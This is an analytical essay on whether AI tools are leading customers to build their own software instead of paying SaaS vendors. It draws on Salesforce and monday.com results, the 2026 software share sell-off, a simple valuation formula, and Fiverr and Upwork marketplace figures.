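Marc Benioff has said that Salesforce has lengthened its agreements with customers of every size, and the company's contracted revenue can be used to partly check this. If many customers had signed for longer, revenue due more than a year ahead should have grown faster than revenue due within a year. Revenue due more than a year ahead grew by only about 5%, from $30.1 billion to $31.7 billion. He may still be right, because longer terms affect the total only as old contracts are renewed.

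Salesforce's totals combine small and large customers, so many small ones could leave without changing the totals much. If 1,000 customers like Hank AI and Atonom dropped their $40,000 contracts, Salesforce would lose $40 million a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue it expects this year. More than 10,000 would have to leave to lower its growth by one percentage point. The good results are therefore evidence that large customers haven't left in significant numbers, but they don't show whether small ones have stayed.

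A smaller vendor should feel such losses sooner. Revenue at monday.com, which sells task boards and other work-management software, grew 19% in the third quarter of 2026, as חביב ולדהורן reported in *מאנדיי עקפה את הצפי, המנכ"לים מזכירים* (2026). The company raised its forecast for the year but expects growth of only about 14% in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *monday.com Targets $380 Million to $382 Million in Fiscal 2026’s Final Quarter* (2026). The company blamed its investment priorities and the disruption of becoming an AI-first company. Bain's consultants consider task boards easy for outside AI to take over, so customers may also be buying less, but changing its own products could slow the company's growth even if they aren't.

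Slower growth could also mean that monday.com is finding fewer new customers. Asana, which sells a similar product, grew in its 2026 financial year even though its existing customers were spending less.

### What happened to software shares

The S&P Software & Services Index fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026. Klotz writes that investors expected companies to build more software themselves and pay vendors less. That was only one of the fears behind the sell-off, which began with Anthropic's tool for in-house lawyers.

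In late August, Henriques and his co-authors estimated that software companies had lost about $2 trillion in value over the previous year. Salesforce's shares were then down about 20% for the year and 40% from their peak. By November, monday.com's shares had fallen 40% since January. They dropped again after its third-quarter results, even though sales beat analysts' estimates, according to FinancialContent's *monday.com’s (NASDAQ:MNDY) Q3 2026 sales top estimates but stock drops* (2026).

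Henriques and his co-authors write that early in the year pessimists expected AI to make many software companies obsolete, but by August they were predicting that vendors would have to spend more to win customers and would have less power over prices. Customers who can credibly threaten to build their own software could have that effect, but so could ordinary competitors.

### What a share price can and can't reveal

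A simple formula shows why so many different worries can lower a share price by the same amount. If a company's profits grow at a steady rate for ever, its value today is:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is what investors want to earn each year for taking the risk. Suppose a vendor will make a profit of $100 million next year, its profits will then grow by 5% a year, and investors require a 10% return. The vendor is worth $100 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $2 billion. Any one of the following changes would cut that value by 25%.

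| What changes | New value |
|---|---|
| Investors expect growth of 3.3% a year instead of 5% | $1.5 billion |
| They expect every year's profit to be 25% lower | $1.5 billion |
| They require a return of 11.7% because the future looks riskier | $1.5 billion |
| They see a one-in-four chance that the vendor will soon be worthless | $1.5 billion |

None of these requires a customer to have built anything yet. The third requires only that investors be less sure of the company's profits, not that they expect lower ones. The share price shows that investors think worse of the company's future than they did, and roughly by how much, but not why.

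Small disappointments can also cause large falls in share prices. The midpoint of Salesforce's December forecast was about $12.2 billion, roughly 1% below the $12.34 billion that analysts had expected. Wheatley reports that the shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. In the invented example, the company's value would fall by 10% if investors lowered their long-term growth estimate from 5% to 4.4%.

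Current results can't settle the argument, because most of a company's value comes from profits in later years. In the same example, the first five years of profits account for about a fifth of the $2 billion. Henriques and his co-authors call the sell-off a misguided panic and point to Salesforce's growing AI revenue. They may be right about Salesforce, but a good year in 2026 is weak evidence that customers won't build their own software in 2032.

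Economists often try to isolate the cause of a share price change with an event study. They estimate how much the share would normally have moved with the market that day and attribute the rest of the change to a piece of news. If the market falls 1% and a vendor's share that usually moves in line with it falls 6%, they attribute five percentage points of the fall to the news. This method works badly for February 2026 because Anthropic's tool and the Palantir executives' comments about AI-written software came within days of each other. A release that made agents better at writing software, but no better at doing office work, would be a cleaner test.

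Such a test would still leave out many of the most exposed companies. The index includes only listed companies, and many makers of screen recorders, PDF tools and other narrow products are small and privately owned, so any loss of their customers would not show up in share prices.

### Question sites and freelancers

Stack Overflow's collapse is a poor model for payroll or customer-records software, although people sometimes cite falling demand in nearby markets like this one as a warning for SaaS. Questions on the site had already fallen by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was available. Programmers could also switch to an AI assistant without ending a contract or moving records.

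Freelance marketplaces are a closer comparison because customers there pay for work, some of it programming. Malo and colleagues report that Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that its marketplace revenue fell by 15.5%. Management partly blamed AI, especially for work that is easy to automate, but also mentioned weaker traffic to the site. The remaining buyers spent more on average.

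Upwork lost far less business, with 4.1% fewer active clients and a 3.6% drop in their total spending. Both companies also sell design, writing and many other services, so these figures don't show how many customers had AI write a program that a freelancer would once have written. Customers who stopped hiring freelancers also didn't necessarily cancel a software subscription. Upwork reported more AI-related work, and some of it may come from companies that want help building their own software.
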